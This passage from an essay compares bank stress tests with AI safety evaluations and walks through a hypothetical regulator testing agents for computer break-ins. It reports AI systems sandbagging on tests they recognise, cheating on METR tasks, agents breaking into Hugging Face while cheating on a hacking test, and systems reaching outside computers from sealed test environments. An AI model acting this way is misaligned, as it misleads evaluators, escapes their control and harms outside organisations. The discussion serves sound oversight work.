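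Bank supervisors can base their scenarios on past recessions, even if they have too few of them. AI has produced incidents but no catastrophe from which to estimate how severe a test should be. Test results also go out of date quickly. Once results are averaged over two years, American banks' requirements will rest on balance sheets about 18 months old. Mehta estimates that new AI capabilities arrive on a cycle of weeks to quarters, so a result that old could describe a system nobody uses any more.

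An AI system may also behave differently because it is being tested. A bank's managers can prepare for a stress test, but the test doesn't change how its loans perform. Mehta cites research showing that leading AI systems can choose to do worse on a test they recognise, and researchers have measured a rise in systems' awareness of tests. In June 2026, METR estimated how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an OpenAI system could complete half the time. The estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the system cheated.

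Testing an AI system can cause the harm the test is meant to detect, because the test runs the real system. A bank stress test is a calculation, so no bank loses money while a supervisor runs it. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test, and Anthropic's systems got into outside organisations' computers from test environments that should have been sealed.

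Finally, it is hard to tell how far a result applies outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it was very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, added that results are less accurate for groups of agents than for single models.

Mehta takes seriously the objection that ratios and buffers could make AI oversight look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. He replies that he offers his measures for regulators to test and correct, and that he copies the purpose of the banking rules rather than their form. That is a reasonable argument for trying the measures, but it would be a weak one for telling the public that a system is safe because its score is below a limit.

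### A hypothetical test from start to finish

Suppose a regulator worries that AI agents doing ordinary office work might break into other computers. It first chooses a scenario in which each system gets 300 tasks in a sealed, simulated company network, where breaking into another computer would make the task easier. It also has to decide whether to test the system with its safeguards on, as customers will use it, or off, in case someone removes them. It keeps them on for the official result and runs a separate exploratory test with them off.

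Next, the regulator needs a pass mark. It decides to allow break-ins in at most 3% of runs, but has no past crisis to justify that number. The test tasks are deliberately tempting, so break-ins should be rarer in ordinary use, though nobody knows how much rarer. If the system will do a million tasks a day, even one break-in per 1,000 tasks would mean 1,000 a day. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, even just for tasks like those in the test, the regulator would need about 3,000 runs with no break-ins.

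The system breaks into another computer in six of the 300 runs. In 150 of the others, its written reasoning suggests that it has recognised the test. The result depends on what the regulator does with those runs:

| Treatment of the 150 runs | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as normal | 6 ÷ 300 = 2% | Pass |
| Leave them out | 6 ÷ 150 = 4% | Fail |
| Count them as failures | 156 ÷ 300 = 52% | Fail |

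The regulator should choose a rule before it sees the results, because afterwards the developer will argue for the first row. Leaving the runs out seems the most defensible, though the system may also have recognised the test in runs where its reasoning showed no sign of it. Even the 2% figure is uncertain, because with only six break-ins in 300 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 4.3%.

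For this reason, a single pass mark would be a crude way to decide what happens to a system. The regulator could instead allow normal release below 1%, require human approval for risky actions between 1% and 5%, and block release above 5%. At 4%, the developer could still sell the system, but a person would have to approve any attempt to connect to another computer.

The developer then changes the system and asks for another test. If a bad system has a 20% chance of passing by luck, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The regulator therefore has to limit the number of attempts or combine their results. It also has to use new questions each time and set a rule for later updates. It might require a full test whenever the developer retrains the system or gives it new tools, and a shorter one for smaller changes.

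The regulator publishes the rate, the scoring rule, the number of runs and what its staff couldn't examine. It keeps the questions secret until it retires them. After release, the developer must report any real break-ins. Those reports would give the regulator its first evidence of whether systems that did well in the test cause less trouble in use, and whether its limits were roughly right.
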